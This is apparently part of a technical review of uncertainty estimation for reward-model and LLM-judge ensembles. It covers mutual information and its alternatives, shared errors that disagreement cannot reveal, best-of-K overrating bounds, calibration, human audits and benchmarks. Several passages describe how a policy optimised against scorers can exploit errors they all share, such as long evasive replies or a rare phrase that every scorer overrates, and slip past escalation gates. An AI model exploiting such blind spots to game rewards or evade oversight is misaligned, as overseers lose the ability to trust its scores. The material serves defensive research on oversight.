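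Christensen and colleagues offer another partial explanation. They trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters and found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where a small ensemble cannot have a large epistemic share. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share again. Christensen and colleagues do not regard this limit as the only cause of the collapse. It cannot be, because collapse also occurs in predictions that are far from certain.

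Lower scores are not necessarily less useful, because a gate mainly needs to put judgments in the right order. In the experiments by Christensen and colleagues, larger networks had lower epistemic scores but were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch also saw a slight improvement on digits, although Fellaji and Pennerath had found a marked deterioration on CIFAR-10. Lower scores are a bigger problem for a gate with a fixed threshold. If developers replace a reward model with a larger one and keep the old threshold, the gate will escalate fewer judgments whether or not the new model makes fewer mistakes.

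Collapse does more harm when models agree on inputs they get wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that make predictions about graphs, which are sets of connected points. When test inputs differed from the training data, errors grew, but averaging an ensemble improved the loss by less than 3%. The networks computed almost the same function despite having different weights.

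Language models fit this pattern only in part. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much models of similar size disagreed about the next token, using 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings of smaller models they trained themselves. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is now the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. At those rates, a model ten times larger shows 17% to 37% less disagreement. The avoidable error that remained after they combined the models' predictions fell faster. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of avoidable error, even as it shrank. How quickly the share grows is uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

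In experiments with small models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained ensemble members together for a time and then separately. The later the members separated, the less they disagreed. A formula fitted to these results predicts that members separating halfway through training would disagree about 63% less than fully independent models, and that members separating with a tenth of training left would disagree about 82% less. Members that trained only low-rank adapters after separating disagreed two to four times less than members that separated at the same point and kept updating all their weights. Most reward-model ensembles also share early training, because their members start from the same pretrained language model. Preference training is a different task from next-token prediction, so the exact reductions may differ, but a low score from such an ensemble is weak evidence that the models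 have learned the answer.

### What the number is good for

The values for the uniform belief and the even bet make sense as measures of how much we would learn from a label, though they look wrong as measures of ignorance. Under the even bet, one label shows which way everyone votes, so it provides 1 bit of information. Under the uniform belief, one label for A moves the average of p from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves most values possible. Someone who can label only one of the two pairs and wants to learn as much as possible should choose the pair with the even bet.

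*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) develops this defence by distinguishing two quantities that mutual information might estimate. The first is how much a prediction's uncertainty would fall after unlimited new data, which is what people usually mean by reducible uncertainty. The second is how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. In two simple models that allowed exact calculation, mutual information was closer to the second quantity. As an estimate of the first, it could be far off when the models had seen little data, because such models simulate future data badly.

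Bickford Smith and colleagues then compared mutual information with the entropy of the averaged prediction as ways of choosing examples to label. Entropy came closer to the long-run reduction in uncertainty, but choosing by mutual information gave more useful examples. They suggest this is because active learning proceeds a few labels at a time, so short-run gains matter most. They do not claim that the finding holds in every setting, but it shows that success at choosing training data is poor evidence that a score measures everything a model has yet to learn.

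On this reading, mutual information suits a gate that collects labels for the next round of training better than one that escalates judgments. A label can provide a lot of information about a model's parameters without changing which response the model picks, as with the models at 0.8 and 1.0.

### Reducible by which data?

Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that how much of an uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data will come from. Young (2026) proves this point in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using an example with two kinds of input. All the training examples are of kind 0, and their labels are fair coin tosses. Inputs of kind 1 all have the same label, a hidden bit that is independent of the coin tosses. The model has to predict the label of a kind 1 input.

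The mutual information between that label and the hidden bit remains 1 bit however many training examples the model sees. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more training data would remove, none of this uncertainty is epistemic, but the standard measure counts all of it as epistemic. Yet a single label of kind 1 would remove it completely. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure.

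One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts this, but then the same number could be a reason to collect either more data or different data. For the Yoruba pair in test judgment 3, another million English labels might not reduce the uncertainty at all, while a few hundred labels from Yoruba speakers might be enough. More of the same data does eventually help if a small share of it is relevant, but if one training example in 10,000 is of kind 1, reducing the uncertainty takes on the order of 10,000 examples.

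Young also tested whether an ensemble's mutual information would match the true epistemic uncertainty. In a noisier version of the problem, labels of kind 1 matched the hidden bit 90% of the time, so the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout. Eight small networks learned to predict these labels across many draws of the hidden bit. Their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every network converged on 0.5, the prediction with the lowest average loss. If the networks had faithfully sampled the hidden bit's possible values, half would have predicted 0.1 and half 0.9.

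This collapse depends on training that leads every network to the same best prediction. Ensembles that fit one fixed dataset can behave differently. For linear models with more parameters than training examples, Young proves that disagreement is proportional to the variance of the random starting weights. The developer chooses this variance, and so can increase disagreement without changing what the data reveal. Real ensembles fall between these two cases, so their mutual information may depend as much on the training procedure as on what they have learned from the data.

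### What other measures repair

The alternatives to mutual information are easier to compare when each is tied to a decision. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the action that is best under their beliefs. This definition gives entropy when the task is to report a probability under a logarithmic penalty, and variance when the task is to estimate a number under a squared-error penalty. In both cases, the epistemic part is how much the expected loss would fall if the person learned p.

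A gate for preference judgments often has the simpler task of picking the response that an annotator would choose. If every wrong pick has a loss of 1, the epistemic part is the fall in the probability of a wrong pick. The table applies the three measures to the earlier examples.

| Belief about p | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of p | Fall in the chance of a wrong pick |
|---|---|---|---|
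| Even bet between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Even bet between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Even bet between 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Certain that p is 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column handles the bets around 0.5 and 0.9 as an escalation gate should. When p is either 0.8 or 1.0, A is the better pick either way, so learning p would not change the pick. When p is either 0.4 or 0.6, learning it would reduce the chance of a wrong pick from 0.5 to 0.4. But a gate that scales the size of a reward would need to distinguish 0.8 from 1.0, so the zero for the bet around 0.9 would be a defect there.

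Sale and colleagues propose variance as the general replacement. It also splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is total uncertainty, and the terms on the right are the aleatoric and epistemic parts, in that order. Variance does not change when a belief moves without changing shape, so it fixes the failure in the last row of the table of properties. Several other problems remain. The uniform belief has only a third of the maximum epistemic value, compared with 28% under mutual information. The total still depends only on the average of p, and the aleatoric part is still an average over values of p that may be wrong.

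Variance also has a weakness near certainty. Toure and Stephens point out that it can never exceed p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability. When p̄ is 0.99, the variance is at most about 0.01, however much the models disagree. Toure and Stephens correct for this by dividing the variance for each possible outcome by twice that outcome's average probability. The results add up to approximately the mutual information. The correction therefore brings back the dependence on where a belief is centred, which variance had removed, because any measure that gives extra weight to disagreement near 0 and 1 must depend on it.

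Toure and Stephens tested their measure on photographs of the retina, using it to decide which cases of diabetic eye disease a model should refer to a doctor. For the dangerous grades of the disease, risk as they defined it was 34.7% lower than with mutual information. Much of the benefit probably came from separating uncertainty about dangerous grades from uncertainty about harmless ones, a distinction that has no equivalent when the only outcomes are A and B. They also found that the method of generating predictions mattered at least as much as the formula applied to them.

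Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, applied the variance split to language models without an ensemble. They estimated the epistemic part from how sensitive a model's prediction was to small changes in its parameters, assuming that all parameters were equally and independently uncertain. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with several plausible but conflicting answers, the two parts combined predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.63. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the result was close to chance. Replacing entropy with variance therefore does not make the score a reliable predictor of errors.

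Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, explain why no formula of this kind could be enough. They consider the loss that results from comparing the models' beliefs with the truth, and show that for a wide class of loss functions it has three parts:

expected loss = bias + epistemic uncertainty + aleatoric uncertainty

Logarithmic loss gives mutual information as the epistemic part, and squared error gives variance. Alamri and colleagues therefore regard the dispute over properties as a dispute about which loss to use. Both decompositions also include a bias term, the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The models' predictions alone are not enough to calculate it. In test judgment 4, all five models gave A a probability of about 0.95. If 95% of people prefer B, the bias under logarithmic loss is 3.8 bits, but the epistemic part is zero under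 either loss.

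## What can disagreement between models not reveal?

Disagreement measures how far apart the models in an ensemble are, but a gate needs an estimate of how far they are from the truth. Training can only produce functions that the architecture, pretraining and training method allow (the model class). If every function in that class errs in the same direction on a response, the models will agree and be wrong. Alamri and colleagues list this bias separately from epistemic uncertainty.

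### Bias can look like human disagreement

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that bias should count as epistemic uncertainty because better data or a better model would reduce it, but the usual estimates leave it out. The paper traces epistemic uncertainty to five sources, and an ensemble whose members share one training set reliably shows only one of them.

| Source | Cause | Does the ensemble show it? |
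|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No function in the model class matches the truth | No |
| Estimation bias | Limited data, and techniques that keep models simple, pull training away from the best function in the class | No |
| Data uncertainty | A different training set would have led to different predictions | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | A different random seed would have led to different predictions | Yes |
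| Distributional uncertainty | New inputs differ from the training data | Only where the models happen to diverge |

The missing bias often ends up in the aleatoric estimate. Consider a network that predicts both the average label for an input and the variance of the labels around it. It learns the variance from the distance between the labels and its own prediction, so it ends up with

learned variance = true variance + (true average − predicted average)²

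If annotators' ratings of a response average 3 with a variance of 1, and the network predicts an average of 5, the learned variance is 1 + 4 = 5, where the 4 is the square of the network's error. Four fifths of the apparent disagreement among annotators therefore comes from that error.

The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose annotators always prefer the answer with the correct sum, but no model in the class can do the sum. The correct answer comes first half the time, so the models' best prediction is 0.5, and five of them would all predict close to that. The standard formulas then give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, as they do for the contested pair in test judgment 2. A gate would classify the pair as a tie, although any judge that could add would be able to identify the preferred answer.

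Jiménez and colleagues showed the effect on an artificial curve. Its left side oscillated sharply and had almost no noise in the data, while its right side was smooth and noisy. An ensemble of networks smoothed over the oscillations, overestimated the noise on the left and gave low epistemic uncertainty there. With 100 training examples, its epistemic variance averaged 0.007 and its bias 0.147. Variance is in squared units, so it should be compared with the squared bias, which is about 0.022, three times as large. With 500 examples the figures were 0.004 and 0.010.

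They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. This is sensible for ensembles, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. With 100 examples, two Bayesian methods in the same experiment gave average epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2, far above any error the other methods made.

Ensemble disagreement misses both bias and some of the uncertainty due to the training data, but missing the bias is the bigger problem. To measure the data uncertainty, Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. The full variance of the predictions averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random seeds. The variance estimated by an ordinary ensemble was 0.0083. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) found a similar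 pattern on three image tasks and one news task. Resampling the training data contributed between 0.2 and 0.55 times as much mutual information as changing the seed, so ensembles captured the larger component.

Jain and Bates also prove that mutual information estimated from resampled training sets approaches the correct Bayesian value as data accumulate. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly the right probabilities, which they admit is doubtful for neural networks.

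### What averaging keeps

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when several scorers make related errors. The scorers can be reward models or judges, and their scores must first be on a common scale. For scorer j, prompt x and response y, they write

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of the response, and b_j is the scorer's offset for the prompt, so it cannot change which response wins. The error e_j varies between responses and averages zero over the responses being considered. A tendency to overrate long answers is part of e_j because it favours some responses over others.

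We can divide each error into a part c that all the scorers share and a part u_j that belongs to one scorer. With bars for averages over the scorers, the average score is

r̄ = q + b̄ + c + ū

Averaging reduces the individual errors, because some are positive and some negative, but leaves c at its full size. Disagreement is the average squared difference between a scorer's score and r̄, and that difference is

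r_j − r̄ = (b_j − b̄) + (u_j − ū)

The shared error has cancelled, along with the quality. Disagreement therefore contains no trace of it.

To see how much error this can hide, suppose J scorers have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and that their offsets are equal. Then

variance of the average error = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

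With five scorers and a correlation of 0.8, the first formula gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 and the second gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The average has 84% of one scorer's error variance, and the other 16% appears as disagreement. The two always add up to σ², so any error variance that does not appear as disagreement remains in the average.

Afrin and Shihab also express the benefit of averaging J scorers with correlation ρ as an equivalent number of independent scorers, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). For five scorers with a correlation of 0.8, this is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more scorers with the same correlation would hardly help, since averaging even an infinite number would leave 80% of the variance.

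| Correlation between errors | Share of error variance left in the average of five | Share visible as disagreement | Equivalent independent scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 64% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

In this table, disagreement is highest where the average is most accurate because the table holds σ² fixed. If some prompts are harder than others and the correlation stays at 0.8, disagreement and the error in the average rise together in a fixed ratio of 16 to 84, so disagreement ranks the prompts correctly. The ranking fails when the shared fraction of the error differs across judgments, as it does between the Yoruba answers in test judgment 3 and the long, evasive reply in test judgment 4.

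In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the same formula to real judges, scoring each verdict as right or wrong against trusted labels. Five open-weight models with two prompts each made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were individually far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

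The errors of frontier and open-weight judges were barely correlated (0.07). A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%). Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the panel's equivalent size by only 0.11 independent judges.

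### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Hossain and colleagues needed trusted labels to measure these correlations. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can find shared errors without such labels unless it comes with extra assumptions.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Now imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and each scorer's error is e_j − h. Every score in that world is

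(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j

which is the score we already had. The new errors still average zero, so they satisfy the same definition as the old ones. But the average error has changed by h. Any statistic of the scores has the same value in both worlds, whether it is mutual information, a standard deviation or something that nobody has thought of yet. It therefore cannot show which of the two worlds is the real one.

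Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one long and one short, and every scorer gives the long one 3 and the short one 1. Those scores could match the true qualities, as in test judgment 1. Or the true qualities could be 1 for the long response and 3 for the short one, with every scorer overrating the long response by 2 and underrating the short one by 2, as in test judgment 4. The disagreement between scorers is zero in both cases.

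The argument also applies to the other safeguard, a distance-based score. The prompts, responses and embeddings are the same in both worlds, so the score is too. It can only help if errors are larger far from the training data, which is an additional assumption. Training labels do rule out choices of h that contradict the annotators' preferences. But h can be zero on every response like the labelled ones and large elsewhere, and an optimised policy may well move to where h is large.

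If two judges disagree about which of two responses is better, they cannot both be right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm that doesn't require an answer key. The alarm works out which combinations of accuracies are logically possible given the judges' verdicts, and goes off when none of them meets the user's accuracy requirement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) reports that 25 comparisons were enough to prove that a set of graders could not all be more than 46% accurate on every type of verdict. The alarm has no false positives, but it cannot detect an error on which all the judges agree.

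Disagreement between judges can reveal more if we make assumptions about how they err. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that three judges are enough to estimate how often an AI agent succeeds, without any labels, if their errors are independent once we know whether the agent succeeded. The pattern of agreement then determines both the success rate and each judge's accuracy. Shared errors violate this assumption, and the three judges' verdicts cannot show by how much. In the paper's simulation, the average error of the estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as the judges became more dependent. Developers who want to allow for dependence have to get a limit on its size from another source, such as human labels.

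### How far a search can exploit the error

An error in the average score matters more when something is searching for high scores. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-n selection from K responses (best-of-K), with the ensemble's average score as the reward. On average, the ensemble overrates its pick by at most

b̄ + √(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the average error, if the errors are normally distributed. The loss of quality compared with the best of the K responses is on average at most 2√(2v log K). The offset drops out of this second bound because it is the same for every response.

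The square root comes from the shape of the normal distribution. The chance that one error exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2v), so the chance that at least one of K errors exceeds t is at most about K times that. This bound is small unless t is below about √(2v log K). The largest error the search is likely to find therefore grows with the number of attempts, but slowly.

Disagreement between the scorers does not appear in the bound on overrating. For five scorers with σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.8 and no offset, v is 0.84, and the bound is 2.6 with 64 responses and 3.7 with 4,096. If the scorers' errors were independent, v would be 0.2 and the bound for 64 responses would be 1.3.

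The two main assumptions are that the errors average zero over the distribution from which the responses come, and that extreme errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. The responses need not be independent.

The assumption about extreme errors is hard to check from ordinary data. Suppose one response in a million contains a phrase that makes every scorer overrate it by 100 points. This adds only 0.01 to the variance, so a developer who calculated the bound from v would expect the response picked from a million to be overrated by less than 5 points. But there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the million contains the phrase. Afrin and Shihab state that a measured variance does not establish the limit on extreme errors.

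When the assumptions do hold, the bound is conservative. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The square-root growth is known to be exact only for the largest error among many independent responses, and the winning response does not usually have the largest error.

The result also covers a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next attempt, as long as the errors still average zero and extreme errors stay rare given all earlier attempts and scores. Repeated policy training can break these conditions because it moves the policy towards responses that the scorers overrate. The bound therefore applies to best-of-K with a fixed policy but not to unrestricted reinforcement learning.

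Even a valid bound on lost quality could be misleading after such training. If the policy has learned to write only long, evasive replies, every response to a prompt receives the same unearned bonus, which by definition counts as an offset and not as an error. The ensemble may then pick nearly the best of K replies that are all bad.

### Can calibration restore trust?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, A should win 90% of the comparisons in which the model gives A a 0.9 probability of winning. Hoarau (2026) extends this idea to whole ensembles in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, a reply to Jiménez and colleagues. He accepts that nobody can estimate the bias in general, but argues that ensembles can still be trusted locally if they are what he calls epistemically calibrated.

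The condition is that, among inputs for which the models give exactly the same set of predictions, the share of comparisons that A wins equals the average of those predictions. When this holds, the variance between the models accurately measures how far individual models are from the truth, because it equals the average squared distance between a model's prediction and the true share.

Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the average. If the average probability for A is 0.9, A loses one time in ten, whether the models agree or not. A gate used only to predict errors could therefore ignore the spread, though the spread might still help estimate whether a better judge would be more certain.

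The guarantee of local calibration holds on average over a group of inputs, not for each input. Suppose all five models give A a probability of 0.95 in 100 comparisons. Annotators unanimously prefer A in 95 of them and B in the other five. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated on this group and has no epistemic uncertainty, yet it is confidently wrong about five comparisons. Hoarau points out that Jiménez and colleagues define bias relative to the truth for each input, whereas he averages over inputs with the same predictions. He regards the two results as complementary.

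An ensemble that is calibrated on average can lose that calibration when a policy is optimised against it. If the policy learns to produce the kind of response that caused the five errors, A might soon win only 50 of every 100 comparisons that receive the same predictions. Neither the annotators' preferences nor the reward models would have changed, and the ensemble would still report no uncertainty.

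A developer could check for this, but only with labels for the new policy's responses. On a toy problem, Hoarau found that about 200 groups and 10,000 labelled test cases gave a good estimate of the calibration error. Labelling 10,000 pairs would cost $50,000 at the $5 a pair that Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators, and each further round of training could make the estimate out of date. Hoarau's experiments also show that calibration depends heavily on the model class. Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that suited it but was one of the worst methods on small photographs.

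Ameur and colleagues calculate the error that can result when developers reuse an old calibration instead of collecting new labels. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 90% of bad ones from the policy used for calibration. A new policy produces good outputs half the time, and its bad outputs are more persuasive. The judge still accepts 90% of the good outputs but rejects only 50% of the bad ones, so it accepts 70% of all outputs. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated success rate of 75%, although the true rate is 50%.

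In a simulation with four agents, this kind of correction produced errors of up to 0.245 in the success rate and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. The old error rates were exact for the outputs they were measured on, so all of the error came from reusing them.

If the new policy produces kinds of outputs that the calibration labels don't cover, the labels can only narrow its success rate to a range. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, 20% of the outputs were not covered, and the data were consistent with any success rate from 0.445 to 0.645. The true rate was 0.525, but extrapolating from the covered outputs gave 0.431, which is below that range.

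### What an outside anchor adds

The solution is a measurement of quality that does not come from the scorers, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. It might be the known answer to a mathematics problem, a set of tests for a computer program, or a human verdict. An anchor distinguishes the two worlds in the earlier proof because it depends on the true quality, which differs between them. One reliable human label for the long and short responses would show whether the scorers were right.

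In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from several cultures, language-model judges did well by the usual standards. They agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and answers that divided the judges were more likely to divide the humans too. But the human labels showed that the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the answers that humans had simply marked correct.

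Noise in an anchor can look like the shared error that developers are trying to detect. If an anchor reports q + η, where η is random noise, then each scorer's measured error is e_j − η, with the same η for every scorer. Suppose five scorers have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the anchor's noise also has a variance of 1. Each measured error then has a variance of 2, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The panel appears to be worth 1.7 independent scorers instead of five. Disagreement between the scorers can't reveal this problem because the anchor's noise doesn't affect it.

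An anchor can also hide a shared error. If developers use another language model as the anchor and it overrates long answers by as much as the scorers do, subtracting the anchor's score cancels the bias, and the scorers seem to have no shared error.

Afrin and Shihab correct for random noise by adding a second anchor. Developers measure the scorers' errors once against each anchor and calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors, the noise does not bias the covariance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single anchor gave estimates of up to 1.63 as its noise increased, while two anchors gave 0.62 throughout. Independence is again hard to achieve. Two similar language models would not be independent enough, so an exact test combined with a held-out judge is a better choice. Exact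 tests are rarely available for open-ended prompts, where two held-out reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as anchors had a correlation of −0.21 with each other.

How many anchored examples developers need depends on what they want to know. An estimate of the average correlation between judges seems fairly robust, since Hossain and colleagues found that flipping between 1% and 10% of their trusted labels moved it only from 0.208 to 0.226. A guarantee about the worst outcome of a search requires many more examples. With 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab estimated a typical error variance of 0.017, but had to add 0.61 to allow for the small sample, which made the guarantee useless. They calculated that they would need about 100,000 pairs.

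Ameur and colleagues propose random audits as a cheaper routine. Each output has a known probability of going to a human, and the estimate of the policy's success rate combines a prediction for every output with a correction from the audited ones:

estimate = average of [m + (R/φ) · (Y − m)]

Here m is the predicted success of an output, based for instance on the judge's verdict, and φ is the probability that the output is audited. R is 1 if a human checks the output and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human verdict. With a 10% audit, each correction counts ten times, once for the checked output and nine times for similar outputs that nobody checked. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor or the policy changes, because the developer controls the audit probabilities. In a simulation, auditing 12% of outputs kept the average error in the success rate at about 0.02, while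 reusing old calibration labels gave errors of 0.08 to 0.19.

This kind of audit measures how often judgments are wrong and can uncover a pattern of shared errors, but it does not correct the judgments that nobody checks. It also requires every output to have some chance of being audited. A gate that sends only high-disagreement judgments to humans would never send test judgment 4, so the human labels it collects would never reveal the problem. Uncertainty can still help decide what to audit, and Ameur and colleagues derive a rule that audits uncertain outputs more often while keeping a minimum probability for all the others. The gain was small in their simulation, where auditing every output with the same probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than that of the best possible rule.

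## Do the two parts separate when tested?

Researchers can't observe the true epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty of a prediction, so they test the split by making a change that should affect only one part and checking which estimates change.

### Changing one part at a time

Researchers can add label noise by replacing some of the training labels with random ones, which makes the labels harder to predict however much the model learns. The aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay the same. Shrinking the training set should raise the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged. Researchers can also give the model inputs unlike its training data and check whether the epistemic estimate is higher for them. When several people have labelled the same input, researchers can compare the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of those labels.

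None of these tests reliably isolates one kind of uncertainty. Blurring a photograph makes it unfamiliar but also removes detail, so some of the added uncertainty is aleatoric. Random labels make it harder for a model to learn from the correct ones, which adds some epistemic uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues object to using unfamiliar inputs at all, because distance from the training data does not always produce high epistemic uncertainty.

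In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) avoid such stand-ins by building 13 partly synthetic datasets with known posteriors, so they can compare each estimate with a correct value. That value still depends on the definition used. They use one main definition and also check the estimates against several common alternatives.

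### Two estimates that rise together

The first broad benchmark came from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and ran them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, which the entropy split requires.

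On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 means that both estimates put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A gate that escalated the inputs with the highest epistemic estimates would therefore have chosen many of the same inputs using the aleatoric estimates.

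Each estimate was also unremarkable at measuring its own kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues tested epistemic uncertainty by mixing ordinary photographs with corrupted ones. The best of the twelve methods was a shallow ensemble, in which several output heads share one backbone, as in the reward-model ensembles that need less compute. But that result came from a scoring formula other than mutual information. With mutual information, the ensemble did no better than a single ordinary network. For aleatoric uncertainty, the estimates from almost all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of human labels.

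Most methods were also within 0.014 AUROC of the single network at predicting which classifications were wrong, so a gate meant only to catch errors would have gained little from the more elaborate methods. On ImageNet, the scores predicted errors almost as well on heavily corrupted photographs as on clean ones, even though accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, they became worse at predicting errors as the classifier's accuracy fell.

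The Mahalanobis method, a distance-based score, behaved very differently from the rest. It was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but it was uncorrelated with human disagreement and could not distinguish correct from incorrect classifications of ordinary images. However, it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same severity as the test, and its advantage disappeared one severity level higher. Another method based on the density of embeddings was the worst detector, with an AUROC of 0.675, so the benchmark doesn't support a general conclusion about methods of this kind.

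### Correlation can be real

Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be highly correlated even when the split works. Suppose half the pairs in a test set are in English and annotators agree on them, while the other half are in Yoruba and annotators are divided. For a reward model trained on English, both kinds of uncertainty would be low on the English pairs and high on the Yoruba pairs, so even perfect estimates of the two would be highly correlated.

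de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, make this argument against the benchmark, and Toure and Stephens accept it. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated part of it. ImageNet has fewer examples of ambiguous images, so models should know less about them, and they calculated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. The calculation has a weakness, since it compares human labels with the models' own epistemic estimates, and noise in either would make the real connection look smaller. Still, it would take a lot of noise to turn 0.45 into 0.99.

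In other applications, correlation alone doesn't show whether a method has separated the two parts. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used separate methods for them, yet one model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.91. This may be because fire danger is both noisy and poorly understood in the same places. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which follows objects through video, also built its estimates separately and found correlations below 0.09. However, two estimates can be uncorrelated because one of them measures nothing useful.

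### Consistency and orthogonality

De Jong and colleagues ask for two properties instead. An estimate is consistent if it rises with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, and orthogonal if it stays the same when only the other kind changes. An estimate needs both properties. Total uncertainty would pass a test of consistency alone, because it rises with label noise and with a smaller training set, even though it does not separate the two kinds. A constant would pass a test of orthogonality alone.

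They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, and then on labels of which between 0% and 100% were shuffled. For each series they calculated how closely each estimate followed the loss of accuracy. Their error measure averages the distance of four correlations from their ideal values:

error = ¼ · (|ρ(a, noise) − 1| + |ρ(e, size) − 1| + |ρ(a, size)| + |ρ(e, noise)|)

Here a and e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, "noise" is the accuracy lost to shuffled labels, and "size" is the accuracy lost to a smaller training set. A perfect split scores 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates could score 0.5 by being fully consistent but not at all orthogonal, so a score above 0.5 is worse than not splitting.

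De Jong and colleagues compared two ways of splitting uncertainty on four datasets: two of images, one of wine chemistry and one of brain signals. The entropy split had average errors of 0.36 to 0.46, depending on which method produced the multiple predictions. Flipout, which adds random changes to a network's weights, had the lowest average, and ensembles came second. The other split, Gaussian logits, has a network predict a mean and a variance for each class's score before the scores become probabilities. Its average errors ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. Its epistemic estimate rose with label noise, which is a bad failure of orthogonality, and with some methods the estimate did not fall reliably as the training set grew.

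The next table breaks down the results for ensembles with the entropy split. The last two rows ignore the sign of the correlation.

| Correlation | Ideal | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate with label noise | 1 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| Epistemic estimate with smaller training set | 1 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.734 |
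| Aleatoric estimate with smaller training set | 0 | 0.947 | 0.902 | above 0.9 |
| Epistemic estimate with label noise | 0 | 0.015 | 0.312 | above 0.9 |
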